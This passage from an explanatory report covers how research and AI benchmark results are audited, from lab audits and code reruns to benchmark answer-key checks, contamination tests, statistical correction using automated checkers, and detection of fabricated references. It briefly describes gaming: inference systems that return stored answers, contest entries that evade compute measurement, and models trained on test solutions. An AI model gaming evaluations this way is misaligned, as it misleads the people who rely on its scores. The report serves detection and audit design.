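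Science Foundation Ireland says the reviews raised awareness of good practice, but its description doesn't give the number of reviews, faults or penalties. Supporters of audits, including Glick and Barnett and colleagues, have cited the Irish programme as a precedent. The programme shows that a funder can introduce some scrutiny of data, but it provides no evidence that random audits improve research. The funder became part of a new agency, Research Ireland, on August 1, 2024, according to Science Foundation Ireland's *Establishment of Taighde Éireann*.

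### Rerunning code before publication

Since 2004, the American Economic Association, which publishes eight journals, has required authors to supply their data and code. That made the files easier to get but didn't ensure that they worked. In several earlier studies of published papers, at least half of the packages of data and code did not fully reproduce the results.

Since 2019 the American Economic Association has checked the data and code behind a paper before publishing it. *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* (Vilhuber, Son and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. Once a journal conditionally accepts a paper, a team at Cornell University examines the authors' instructions, traces where the data came from and runs the code if it can. The authors receive a report and can fix problems before final acceptance. The team checked more than 1,000 articles in its first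 two years. Code was missing surprisingly often, sometimes for a key part of the analysis.

Undergraduates do most of the work. In a typical week during the period described, 15–20 students worked on papers, for up to ten hours each during term, at $13.45 an hour. If they worked ten hours a week all year and checked 500 articles, each article would take 16–21 hours and cost about $210–280 in wages. The actual cost is higher, because students work longer hours in the holidays and the estimate leaves out supervisors, computing and the authors' time. Even so, rerunning code takes much less time than checking medical records. At eight hours a day, the visits for ICON6 alone would have taken as long as checking roughly 230–300 economics articles.

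Because the association checks every paper, it can correct papers that a 10% sample would miss. But the team can't always run the code, since some papers use confidential data, and a package that runs perfectly can still contain a mistake in the data or method. Vilhuber and colleagues argue that a complete package at least makes such mistakes easier for other researchers to find. They leave open whether checking before publication is the most efficient approach.

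In 2019 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, also said that journals "should consider ways to ensure computational reproducibility", as far as law and ethics allow, and acknowledged practical difficulties. *Trust but Verify* (Willis and Stodden, 2020) describes this more strongly, as a recommendation for "reproducibility audits". Stodden served on the committee that wrote the recommendation.

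Willis and Stodden studied seven schemes, interviewed 17 people who worked on them and examined 27 packages. Besides the economists, only the *American Journal of Political Science* relied on a central team, at the University of North Carolina. The other five relied on editors and reviewers at different institutions. A central team can share computers and expertise, which helps when a reviewer would otherwise need unfamiliar software. The schemes also differed in whether they required a check, what they checked and how they rewarded reviewers, so "reproducible" meant different things in different journals.

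### Audit Clinical Evidence

Readers can audit papers too, without access to the original data. In the *Audit Clinical Evidence* project, auditors look for serious errors in published clinical trials. They test whether the reported numbers are possible, search for duplicated images, and compare the article with trial registers, ethics records and related papers. The project's founders, Jané and Mvududu, described it in November 2026 in *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials*. They invite readers to report suspicious trials, and they give priority to concerns that are specific, reproducible and relevant to clinical research. The audits are therefore targeted, and the project has no fixed audit rate.

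A tool called GRIM checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. If 20 patients each have a whole-number score, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 12.35 and 12.40 are possible but 12.37 is not. A related test, GRIMMER, does the same for standard deviations. Impossible numbers can come from typing errors or invention, and invented numbers can pass both tests.

The first audit covered three 2019 papers on exercise for depression in patients with heart failure. Some patient characteristics and results were identical across the papers, which appeared to report overlapping parts of one trial. Yet they listed different ethics approvals and didn't cite one another. Seven of the nine pairs of averages and standard deviations for the main outcome failed GRIM or GRIMMER. The reported benefit was about three standard deviations, implausibly large for a clinical trial. Seventeen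 meta-analyses and review articles had cited these results.

The second audit found a simpler mistake in a small trial of resistance training for depression in older adults, where the paper had labelled standard errors as standard deviations. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients, so in groups of about 16 it is about a quarter as large. Using it as the standard deviation to calculate the size of the benefit would give an answer about four times too large. Of 24 meta-analyses that reported an effect for this trial, 19 used an inflated value. Correcting one table could therefore improve many later studies, if their authors also redid their calculations.

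The project counts 139 integrity violations across the two audits and says that 26 clinical guidelines cited the affected trials. The count includes both minor and serious issues, so the 139 violations are not all necessarily misconduct. TranspariMED, the group that published the founders' account, did not check their claims. The four papers had also attracted suspicion, so they can't show how common such errors are. The auditors can't impose penalties. They publish their findings, send them to the journal and keep a public record of the correspondence until the journal makes a decision.

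### Objections to auditing scientists

When the US Congress suggested random audits of laboratory records in the late 1980s, some scientists thought the problem was too small to justify them. Davis, in *Fraud*, argued that nobody had clearly shown a large increase in fraud, and that a congressman had pursued a prominent scientist over an ordinary error. Drummond Rennie, a medical journal editor, had proposed random audits in 1988 but didn't think fraud was very common, according to Mervis's *Random Audits Of Raw Data?*. If fraud is rare, random audits are a poor way to catch it, but they can still measure how rare it is. The National Academies' *Misconduct in Science* concluded that the data available at the time were inadequate to estimate the frequency of misconduct.

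False accusations are a particular danger when few labs are guilty. If 1% of labs have committed fraud and auditors wrongly accuse 2% of the honest ones, most of the accused labs will be innocent. The National Academies panel also worried that officials who decide which methods are "correct" might discourage unconventional research. Auditors can reduce both risks by checking for specific faults, such as a missing record, and by letting researchers respond before a verdict, but these safeguards add to the cost.

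Mark Ferguson, the director of Science Foundation Ireland, promised that its audits would be "constructive, polite and educative". Michael Farthing, then the head of the University of Sussex, was firmer, comparing audits to speed cameras. In *Fear of getting caught could reduce scientific misconduct* (Gibney, 2013), he suggested that volunteering for random audits would show a university's strength. A reader of the article objected that dishonest auditors might sabotage a rival's work. Using auditors with no stake in the research, as Brosteanu and colleagues did, makes this less likely. In a small 1993 survey by Glick, nine of 15 biotechnology companies had voluntarily audited their unregulated research. Eight of the nine had found questionable practices, and two had also found fraud.

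**Burden and cost.** Audits are routine in clinical trials, but some investigators have asked the FDA and NCI to reduce them to save time and money, according to a National Academies conference report. The monitoring experiments suggest that organisers could cut much of the checking with little loss. For research in general, Glick estimated in 1992 that audits would cost 1% of research spending and halve the share involving questionable practices, from 10–20% to 5–10%. On those figures, each dollar spent on audits would save $5–10, but the calculation assumes that audits work and counts all money spent on questionable research as wasted. Farthing had not worked out the cost of a pilot at Sussex.

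### Experiments with the audit rate

The trial by Brosteanu and colleagues comes closest to an experiment on audit rates, but it varied monitoring, not the chance of an audit. Every site in the study knew about the planned audits, so any deterrent effect would have applied to both groups. None of the other programmes described here randomly assigned researchers to different audit rates. Barnett and colleagues say that only a trial can settle whether and how audits would work.

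Such a trial would have to be large. A funder could randomly assign researchers to two groups, telling one that it will audit 5% of their papers and the other that it will audit 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious faults from 12% to 6%, auditors would need to check about 350 papers in each group. The 5% group would therefore need to produce about 7,000 papers, and the 20% group about 1,750. A small funder might need many years to reach those totals, but the US National Institutes of Health funds more than 90,000 papers a year, going by the numbers in Barnett and colleagues' cost estimate.

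## Auditing AI benchmark results and AI-written papers

Most AI tests run entirely on computers, so they are easier to repeat than laboratory work. An auditor can sample three things. *Entries* are the scores that companies and researchers submit, and a wrong entry misleads readers about one system. *Items* are the questions or tasks in the test, and a faulty item can distort the score of every system that takes it. *Run logs* record what a system did on each item, and they can help an auditor judge whether its score reflects the skill the test is meant to measure.

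### Rerunning submitted entries

MLPerf is a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. The industry consortium MLCommons organises it and publishes results for running trained models about every six months, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*. Kanter (2026) reports in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* that a record 24 organisations entered the April 2026 round.

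Every submission to MLCommons gets some scrutiny. A May 2024 version of its general submission rules requires submitters to hand over their code and logs, run compliance tests on many of their entries, and review at least one other submission. Competing submitters have a strong motive to look for faults, but they also sit on the committee that settles objections and can vote on their own entries. The committee can waive a problem that changes performance by less than 2% if the submitter promises to fix it in future rounds.

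These rules require audit results within a week of submission, but they don't specify how to choose the entries to audit. Separate rules on auditing the inference benchmarks allow audits only of systems that customers can already buy or rent. If MLCommons drew one of the 24 submitters at random each round, a company that took part every time would be audited about once every 12 years on average. By the formula used earlier, the penalty would have to be at least 23 times the gain from cheating to deter it, even if auditors found every fault. Cheating is riskier than this calculation suggests because competitors also review submissions.

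Jiang (2022) describes the audit itself in *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*. It takes at least four hours and can last several days. The submitter signs a nondisclosure agreement with the auditor and gives the auditor remote access to the machine, or shares a screen and types the commands the auditor dictates. The auditor then works through these checks:

1. **The machine.** The processors, memory, network cards and software have to match the description in the submission.
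2. **The scores.** The auditor picks any of the submitted benchmarks, freely or at random, and has the submitter rerun them. By convention, a difference of 2% or more is material. The system's answers must also still be accurate enough.
3. **Stored answers.** The auditor can ask the submitter to alter the AI model slightly, for instance by removing a layer. A system that really runs the model should then give much worse answers at about the same speed. If the answers stay good, the software may be retrieving them from storage.
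4. **Special treatment.** The submitter has to show that the software's shortcuts also work on models outside the benchmark.

The third check can expose a fault that a simple rerun would miss, because stored answers would reproduce the same impressive score every time.

In MLPerf's early tests of mobile phones, auditors reran every result rather than a sample, according to *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020). They used a phone restored to its factory settings and accepted scores within 5%. Rerunning every result is easier with phones than with data-centre systems. Even one four-hour audit for each of the 24 submitters would take 96 hours of machine time, and some audits take days.

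### Checking only the leaders

Contest organizers can save effort by manually checking only the entries that might win. *Clarification about the evaluation process* describes a contest on the AIcrowd platform in which only the ten teams with the best automatic scores reached the final round. People then checked the finalists' full responses for invented facts, while the automatic scoring was limited to 75 tokens (word fragments).

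Another AIcrowd contest measures how much computation each entry uses. The organiser, ARC, re-evaluates entries privately and checks them by hand before it publishes the final standings, according to *How exactly is phase 1 submission validation going to work?*. ARC removes entries that deliberately evade the measurement. If a winner turns down a prize, it can pass to another team in the top ten.

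The order of these steps affects honest teams just below the cutoff. Suppose four of the top ten teams cheated. In the first contest, the teams in places 11 to 14 would already have missed the final. In the second, they would move up once ARC removed the cheating teams, as long as ARC checked far enough down the list. Both contests check the highest scorers, which does the most to improve the choice of winners because the highest scores tend to be the most inflated. These checks would not measure what share of all entries break the rules.

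### Checking the questions and answer keys

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks, with automatic tests that decide whether a model's code works. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using it after auditing 27.6% of the tasks, chosen from those that models often failed. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. Moen (2026), in *OpenAI abandons SWE-bench Verified*, reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks, none of which its o3 model could consistently solve in 64 attempts.

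The 59.4% therefore doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 have this fault. The true share may not be much higher, because a test that rejects correct code makes a task look hard, and OpenAI examined the tasks that looked hard. An audit of frequently failed tasks would tend to miss the opposite fault, a test that accepts wrong code, because it makes a task look easy.

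If those 82 tests rejected every correct solution, a model that solved all 500 tasks would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left little room for real improvement. A model could still score higher if it had been trained on the expected solutions, and OpenAI found evidence that leading models had been.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI then also audited that benchmark and found serious faults in about 30% of all 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. Faulty tasks don't always stop a model from passing. A model that passed every sound task and no faulty ones would score only about 70%, so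 the best model must have passed at least a third of the faulty tasks.

Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 very difficult questions on many subjects. FutureHouse, which builds AI for science, checked answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that 29% (±3.7 points) conflicted with published research (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, 2025). Scale AI, one of the exam's creators, later did its own checks and found an error rate of 18%.

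The ±3.7 points equal one standard error for a random sample of about 150 questions. The usual 95% range would be about 22% to 36%, which excludes 18%, so the two checks probably also differed in which questions they covered or what they counted as wrong. One disputed explanation stated that nobody had ever found a snakefly in New Zealand. According to an encyclopedia of insects, people introduced snakeflies there, but the insects never became established. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether that makes the answer wrong. FutureHouse's figure can't be extended to the exam's other subjects, such as mathematics, where answers may be easier to verify.

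A better plan is to check every item of a risky type and add a random sample. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) did this after AI agents wrote new tests for 106 programming-contest problems to catch wrong programs that the official tests had accepted. For one agent, the researchers rechecked all 56 verdicts of the types where more than one output can be correct, plus a random sample of up to three verdicts per problem, 163 in total. They overturned none in either group. For the random sample, the Wilson formula puts the upper limit on the error rate at 2.3%. The cap of three gives less weight to problems with many verdicts, so this limit could be too low if the errors are concentrated there.

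Outsiders can't inspect the answer key of a secret test. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* describes a system called TRUCE, in which the test's owner commits to every item in advance and then reveals the items an auditor picks at random. The auditor picks them alone, so nobody else can confirm that the choice was random, which a public draw would let them do.

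### How faulty items change scores and rankings

Suppose a share *e* of the answers in a key are wrong. If a model gets a share *p* of the sound questions right, and its answers match a share *c* of the wrong ones in the key, it scores

$$p(1-e) + ce.$$

If *e* = 18% and neither model ever matches a wrong answer in the key, a model that knows 80% of the answers scores 65.6% and one that knows 75% scores 61.5%. Both scores are too low, and the gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.1, but the order is right. If the weaker model has seen the key in training and reproduces half of the key's errors, it scores 70.5% and moves ahead. It needs to match only about 23% of the wrong answers to draw level.

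Faults in automatic grading can push scores up or down, as two examples quoted in the same account of Humanity's Last Exam show. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for AI chips, left out some checks and overestimated correctness by about 31%. In OSWorld, where AI agents operate a computer, changes to websites broke the grading, which then underestimated performance on the web-browser tasks by 28%.

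### Reading the run logs

Checking logs can reveal a fault in the test conditions even when the benchmark's questions and answers are sound. *CleanScore* tested five small open models on 200 random questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a limit of 320 tokens per answer. Many of the saved answers had been cut off, and two of the models usually wrote their final answers in a format the grading program didn't recognise. The researchers repeated the test with a limit of 768 tokens and a program that accepted both formats.

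| Model | Answers cut off at first | First score | Score after the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.8% | 71.0% | 93.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11.3% | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25.3% | 72.0% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.7% | 47.5% | 69.5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 14.5% | 47.5% | 48.5% |

Qwen2.5-7B moved from third place to first. The researchers counted the cut-off answers across all the logs, but a small sample would have been enough to notice the problem. Ten random answers from Qwen2.5-7B would have about a 97% chance of including at least one that was cut off. Cheating in 1% of runs would be much harder to find this way, since a sample of ten logs would have a 90% chance of containing none.

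Two readers can also draw different conclusions from the same logs. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) tested how often three AI models avoided deceiving a simulated user. They generated 120 conversations with each model and asked all three models to judge them. The table shows the share of conversations that each judge found free of deception.

| Judge | Conversations with GPT-5.5 | Conversations with Opus 4.7 | Conversations with Grok 4.3 |
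|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 ranked first when it was the judge and last when Grok 4.3 was. Random variation alone doesn't explain this, because GPT-5.5's score stayed between 81% and 83% when it judged its own conversations five more times. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gave GPT-5.5 almost the same overall score, but they disagreed about 26 of the 120 conversations. They both flagged only ten of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged.

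The standard of evidence also affects the result. The GPT-5.5 judge rated GPT-5.5 at about 80% when Fogliato and colleagues told it to flag anything plausibly deceptive, and above 90% when they told it to flag only unambiguous cases. An auditor who reports a rate from logs should therefore name the judge and publish its instructions.

### When an audit finds nothing

An audit's *power* is the chance that it will detect a problem of a given size. If that chance is low, finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

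*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent's result depended on its experiments. The researchers gave fresh agents the same starting information, withheld the experimental findings, and asked them to match the result. In each of two tests, all 96 attempts failed, which puts the chance of success per attempt below 4.7% at 99% confidence. The audit could still have missed an easier route to the result, because if the true chance were 1%, 96 attempts would produce at least one success only 62% of the time.

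*CleanScore* was designed to find out whether models do better on published test questions because they saw them in training, but it has much lower statistical power for that question. It used 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Each question had two new versions that kept the same numbers or answer options but changed the wording. A model that had memorised the published wording should do better on the original. The five models scored between 2.5 points lower and 4.5 points higher on the original wording than on the new versions, and none of the ten differences was statistically significant.

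For eight of the ten, the margin of error was between three and six points, so a ten-point advantage would usually have stood out. But models might score higher on the original wording just because it is easier to understand. In a study by Xiao and Cheng that *CleanScore* cites, models scored about 21 points higher on the original wording of a different test that they had never seen. *CleanScore* therefore also estimates the effect of wording, using a control group of new, unpublished questions, each with its own rewordings. It reports an advantage only if the difference remains clear after allowing for this effect.

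The control groups contained only 60 mathematics and 40 science questions, so the final estimates had margins of error of about 12 to 22 points. The researchers calculated that their rule would detect a ten-point advantage in only 5–11% of audits. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has such an advantage. If the rule detects it 10% of the time and produces no false positives, a negative result lowers that chance only to 47%. A control group of 200 questions would roughly halve the margin of error.

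An audit that compares accuracy on published and reworded questions can also miss much of the benefit of training on the published ones. The researchers deliberately trained four models on the published wording of 100 questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on those questions and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen, so the comparison showed only the remaining six points. The audit therefore missed an estimated 76% of the benefit (95% interval 50% to 113%). Checking all 1,319 GSM8K questions would not fix this, because a larger sample doesn't raise the detection probability of each check.

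Writing new problems can reveal some of what rewording misses. *CleanScore* cites GSM1k, a set of new problems matched to GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while others scored about the same on both.

An auditor who finds nothing should therefore report the smallest problem the audit would probably have caught. For four of the ten comparisons, *CleanScore* can rule out an advantage of much more than five points from the exact wording. Reporting this limit is more useful than reporting that it found no contamination, and it doesn't imply that the models never saw the questions.

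### A large collection of AI-written papers

FARS, an automated research system built by the company Analemma, produced 166 AI research papers in 417 hours, at a cost of about $1,120 each. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe the system and an audit of its papers in *FARS*. In three weeks, 55 volunteers wrote 282 usable reviews of 140 papers. They had access to the code, logs and raw data, and looked for eight kinds of integrity problem, including invented references, results that nobody could verify, and methods that didn't match the code. They flagged 39 of the 140 papers (27.9%), even though FARS traces numbers back to its files while it writes.

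The 140 papers aren't a random sample. Analemma selected the reviewers, who then chose papers that matched their own fields and interests, with up to three reviewers per paper. No reviewer chose the other 26. The flagged share of the whole collection would be between 23% and 39%, depending on how many of those 26 would have been flagged. The published list of reviewers includes two of the system's developers.

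The number of reviewers affected the results. Of the 45 papers with one reviewer, 14 reached the acceptance score of 6 out of 10, compared with two of the 95 papers with more than one. When a paper had only one reviewer, a single generous score was enough to give it a high average, and it had fewer chances to be flagged.

The flags suggest that reviewers missed problems. There were 47 flags on 39 papers, so at least 31 of the flagged papers had only one flag, although most papers had two or three reviewers. If reviewers worked independently and raised no false alarms, the best fit is that about 60% of the papers had a problem and each reviewer had about a one in four chance of catching it. This estimate is very rough, because 47 flags on 35 papers would have implied about 40%, and any false alarms would also lower the figure.

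Reviewers flagged a problem in 43.5% of the reviews that gave the lowest score, but in only 2.0% of those that gave a 6. This could mean that weak papers have more integrity problems, or that reviewers give low scores after finding one. Reviewers may also look less carefully for problems in papers they like.

A random sample would have made the overall rate easier to interpret. If Analemma had picked 50 of the 166 papers at random and assigned three reviewers to each, it would have needed 150 reviews, about half as many as it received. At a similar rate of flags, the margin of error would have been about ten percentage points.

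## Using automated checkers to stretch a small audit budget

An automated checker can judge all 1,000 of the venue's results, but some of its verdicts will be wrong. The venue can therefore run the checker on every result and then have people fully audit a random 100. Comparing the two sets of verdicts on those 100 shows how often the checker errs, and the venue can use this to correct the failure rate the checker found across all 1,000. The corrected rate can be more precise than one from the 100 audits alone, but only the checker has judged the other 900 results.

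### Correcting for known errors

Suppose the checker is as good as the checklist in the earlier example. It flags 200 results, of which 100 would fail a full check, and it misses 80 other failures. Its *sensitivity*, the share of failing results it flags, is 100 out of 180, or 56%. Sensitivity is the detection probability *d* of an automated check. Its *specificity*, the share of sound results it passes, is 720 out of 820, or 88%.

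If *p* is the true failure rate, the checker flags a share

$$p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})$$

of all results. Solving for *p* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$p = \frac{\text{share flagged} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

With 20% flagged, this gives 0.078/0.434, or 18%, which is right.

The correction needs accurate inputs. If the venue took the specificity from someone else's test and used 85% instead of 88%, it would estimate a failure rate of 12%. Estimating both rates from its own 100 audits doesn't help much, because those audits would include only about 18 failures. If the checker flagged ten of them, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity would run from 34% to 75%. The method works best with a checker already tested on a very large number of similar results.

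### Prediction-powered inference

A better way to use 100 audits is to correct the checker's average directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average prediction over the whole collection and add the average correction found in the audited sample. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the checker flags result *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the result really fails. The estimate is

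$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} c_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited}} (y_i - c_i).$$

In a typical sample of 100, the checker wrongly flags ten results and misses eight failures. The average correction is therefore −2 points, and the estimate is 20% − 2% = 18%. If the venue draws the audits at random, a poor checker can't bias this estimate, because the audits measure the checker's errors. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula and call it the difference estimator.

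Its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-c)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{N}.$$

The second term applies when the *N* results are a sample from a larger collection. Here the checker has judged the entire collection, so that term disappears and the venue can use the finite-population correction described earlier.

In the example, *y* − *c* is 1 or −1 for 18% of results and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.180. The variance of *y* alone is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.148. Using this checker's raw verdicts therefore makes the estimate *less* precise than ignoring the checker. The trouble is that the formula treats a flag as a whole failure, though only half of the flagged results fail. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the verdicts a weight, λ:

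$$\hat{p} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} c_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited}} (y_i - \lambda c_i).$$

The best weight here is 0.4, the gap between the failure rates of flagged results (50%) and unflagged ones (10%). If the sample contained 21 failures, and 25 flagged results instead of 20, the venue would conclude that it had drawn slightly too many risky results and lower its estimate by 0.4 × 5 = 2 percentage points, from 21% to 19%.

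| Method, with 100 random audits | Variance per audit | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the checker (λ = 0) | 0.148 | ±7.1 |
| Raw verdicts (λ = 1) | 0.180 | ±7.9 |
| Weighted verdicts (λ = 0.4) | 0.122 | ±6.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with both rates estimated from the same audits | 0.703 | ±15.6 |

The last row performs so poorly because the Rogan–Gladen correction, when its rates come from the same sample, is equivalent to using a weight of 2.3. The weighted method reduces the variance by 17%, so 83 audits with the checker are about as good as 100 without it. If the checker gives only a yes-or-no result, the venue would do equally well with a stratified sample that draws flagged and unflagged items in proportion to their numbers.

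The checker must not have been trained on the audited results, or it will look more accurate on them than on the rest. If the venue also wants to use its audits for training, it can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023), which splits the audited results into groups and corrects each group with a checker trained on the others. This wastes less data than setting aside some audits only for training.

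### The squared-correlation rule

The saving depends on the correlation between the checker's verdicts and the truth. With a weight of λ, the variance per audit is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,c) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(c).$$

This is lowest when λ = Cov(*y*, *c*)/Var(*c*). Substituting that weight gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)\,(1-\rho^2),$$

where ρ is the correlation between *y* and *c*. With far more results than audits, the share of audits saved is therefore ρ². In the example ρ is 0.42, and its square is 17%. If the venue treats its 1,000 results as a sample of what authors might submit, the saving is ρ² times the unaudited share, or 16%.

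In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) use this rule to rank automatic measures of translation quality. A measure with a squared correlation of 0.4 saves about 40% of the human judgments. They want to know which of two translation systems is better, so they correlate *differences* between the systems' scores. Squaring removes the sign, so even a measure that tends to prefer the worse translation can save work if it is given a negative weight.

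A squared correlation punishes moderately good checkers. A correlation of 0.7 sounds high but saves only about half of the audits. Rare failures make things worse, as these calculated savings show:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Audits saved if 18% of results fail | Audits saved if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 88% | 17% | 2% |
| 90% | 95% | 66% | 13% |
| 90% | 99% | 83% | 42% |

At a 1% failure rate, most of the middle checker's flags are false alarms, so raising its specificity to 99% would help more than making it catch every failure.

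*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for planning the number of audits. By the rule above, the 630 audits needed for a three-point margin in a collection of 100,000 results would fall to about 520 with the weakest checker in the table and 215 with the middle one. Whether a checker is worthwhile also depends on its cost. If each audit takes 20 hours, a checker that saves 17 audits out of 100 frees 340 hours. If it has to be run on 1,000 results, it is worthwhile when it costs less per result than 20 minutes of an auditor's time.

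### How accurate AI checkers are

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent test in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in the mathematics, numbers, citations and general content of 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. For instance, a subtle citation error slightly misquotes a value from another paper, while a blatant one reverses that paper's conclusion. The table shows the share of errors found by seven of the twelve AI reviewers.

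| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical, built by the researchers | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence request | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence request | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on reviews | 1.1% | 1.7% |

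The top three AI reviewers found 57–73% of even the subtle errors. But performance evidently varies widely between AI reviewers, so a venue can't assume that its own setup performs like the best one. Claude Code, a coding agent, found only 28.8% of the astrophysics errors when asked to write a referee report. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers' calculations and found 61.0%.

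One automated checker never opened a cited paper, although it had access to them. Skepthical, which has to open them, caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 26.7% for the next best system. Requiring the checker to read cited papers gave no advantage in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned that literature.

False alarms are harder to interpret. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on unaltered papers were clearly false. This is a share of flags, so it isn't one minus the specificity. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only 2.8% were clearly false. Most of the others presumably pointed to real flaws in the original papers. A venue that failed every paper with a flag would fail nearly all of them, so it has to decide which flags count and then test that rule against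 full audits. It should be especially careful with flags about mathematics, because 30% of these were clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, pooled over the leading systems.

Other AI models judged which errors each reviewer had found, and a person checked those judgments for only one paper. The planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and they do not include discarded runs or altered data. Newer models are already available, so today's best systems may do better.

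Faulty reasoning may be harder to catch than wrong numbers. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) built *ProReviewer*, a small model that keeps a log of evidence as it reads. It found 27% of the logical errors planted in papers, while the best rival system found 21%. Yet human evaluators preferred its reviews to those of all the rivals on three of four measures of quality. A review can read well and still miss most of the errors, which is a good reason to test a checker on known errors instead of asking people whether they like its reports.

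### Checking every reference

Some checks are cheap enough for a venue to run on every paper instead of a sample. For example, a program can search for each reference to see whether it matches a real publication. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, did this for papers at four computer science conferences, at a cost of about $0.04 per paper in one scan. At that rate, checking the venue's 1,000 results would cost about $40. They counted a reference as a likely fabrication only if the work didn't exist or the author list was largely wrong. About one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two likely fabrications.

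CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes this kind of check on 97.1 million references, which found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that it had reached one in 277 by early 2026. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated.

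Checking everything removes sampling error but not the checker's own errors, which can be large. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. In November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) replaced that figure with 0.14%. The original program had garbled identifiers and lost the spaces between words when it read the references from PDF files. İlter matched 731 of its 939 "phantom" citations to entries in the papers' source files, and none of those was fabricated.

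The new audit read the source files directly. Its first automated pass marked 49 of the 9,012 references it could check as possible fabrications. İlter then reviewed 326 doubtful entries by hand, including those 49, with help from an AI assistant. Thirteen were fabrications, and the first pass had marked only five of them. It had counted the other eight as partial matches because their titles were close to those of real works. By these counts, the first pass had a sensitivity of 38% and a specificity of 99.5%, but nine out of ten of the references it marked were false alarms. By the squared-correlation rule, using the first pass would save only about 4% of the audits needed to estimate the fabrication rate.

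For a fault this rare, a random sample of 100 references would probably contain no fabrications. Reviewing every doubtful entry by hand, as İlter did, makes more sense, but that review left out 8,686 references. To rule out 13 more fabrications among them with 95% confidence, someone would have to check about 1,800 at random and find none.

Many fabricated references mix details of real papers, which makes them hard for a program to recognise. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, found 17 references that combined a real title with false details, including invented authors in every case. An automated comparison of author lists, the check this pattern suggests, caught only two of the nine mixed references in İlter's survey papers. Two of the nine even carried the correct identifier of the work they distorted.

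Different checkers can also give very different totals. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. If one in twenty papers had at least two fabricated citations, as Russinovich and colleagues estimate, a conference of around 5,000 papers would have at least 500. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the biomedical audit with another of about the same size, which covered four collections of papers and estimated almost 147,000 hallucinated citations in 2025. The collections and definitions differ, so both totals could be correct.

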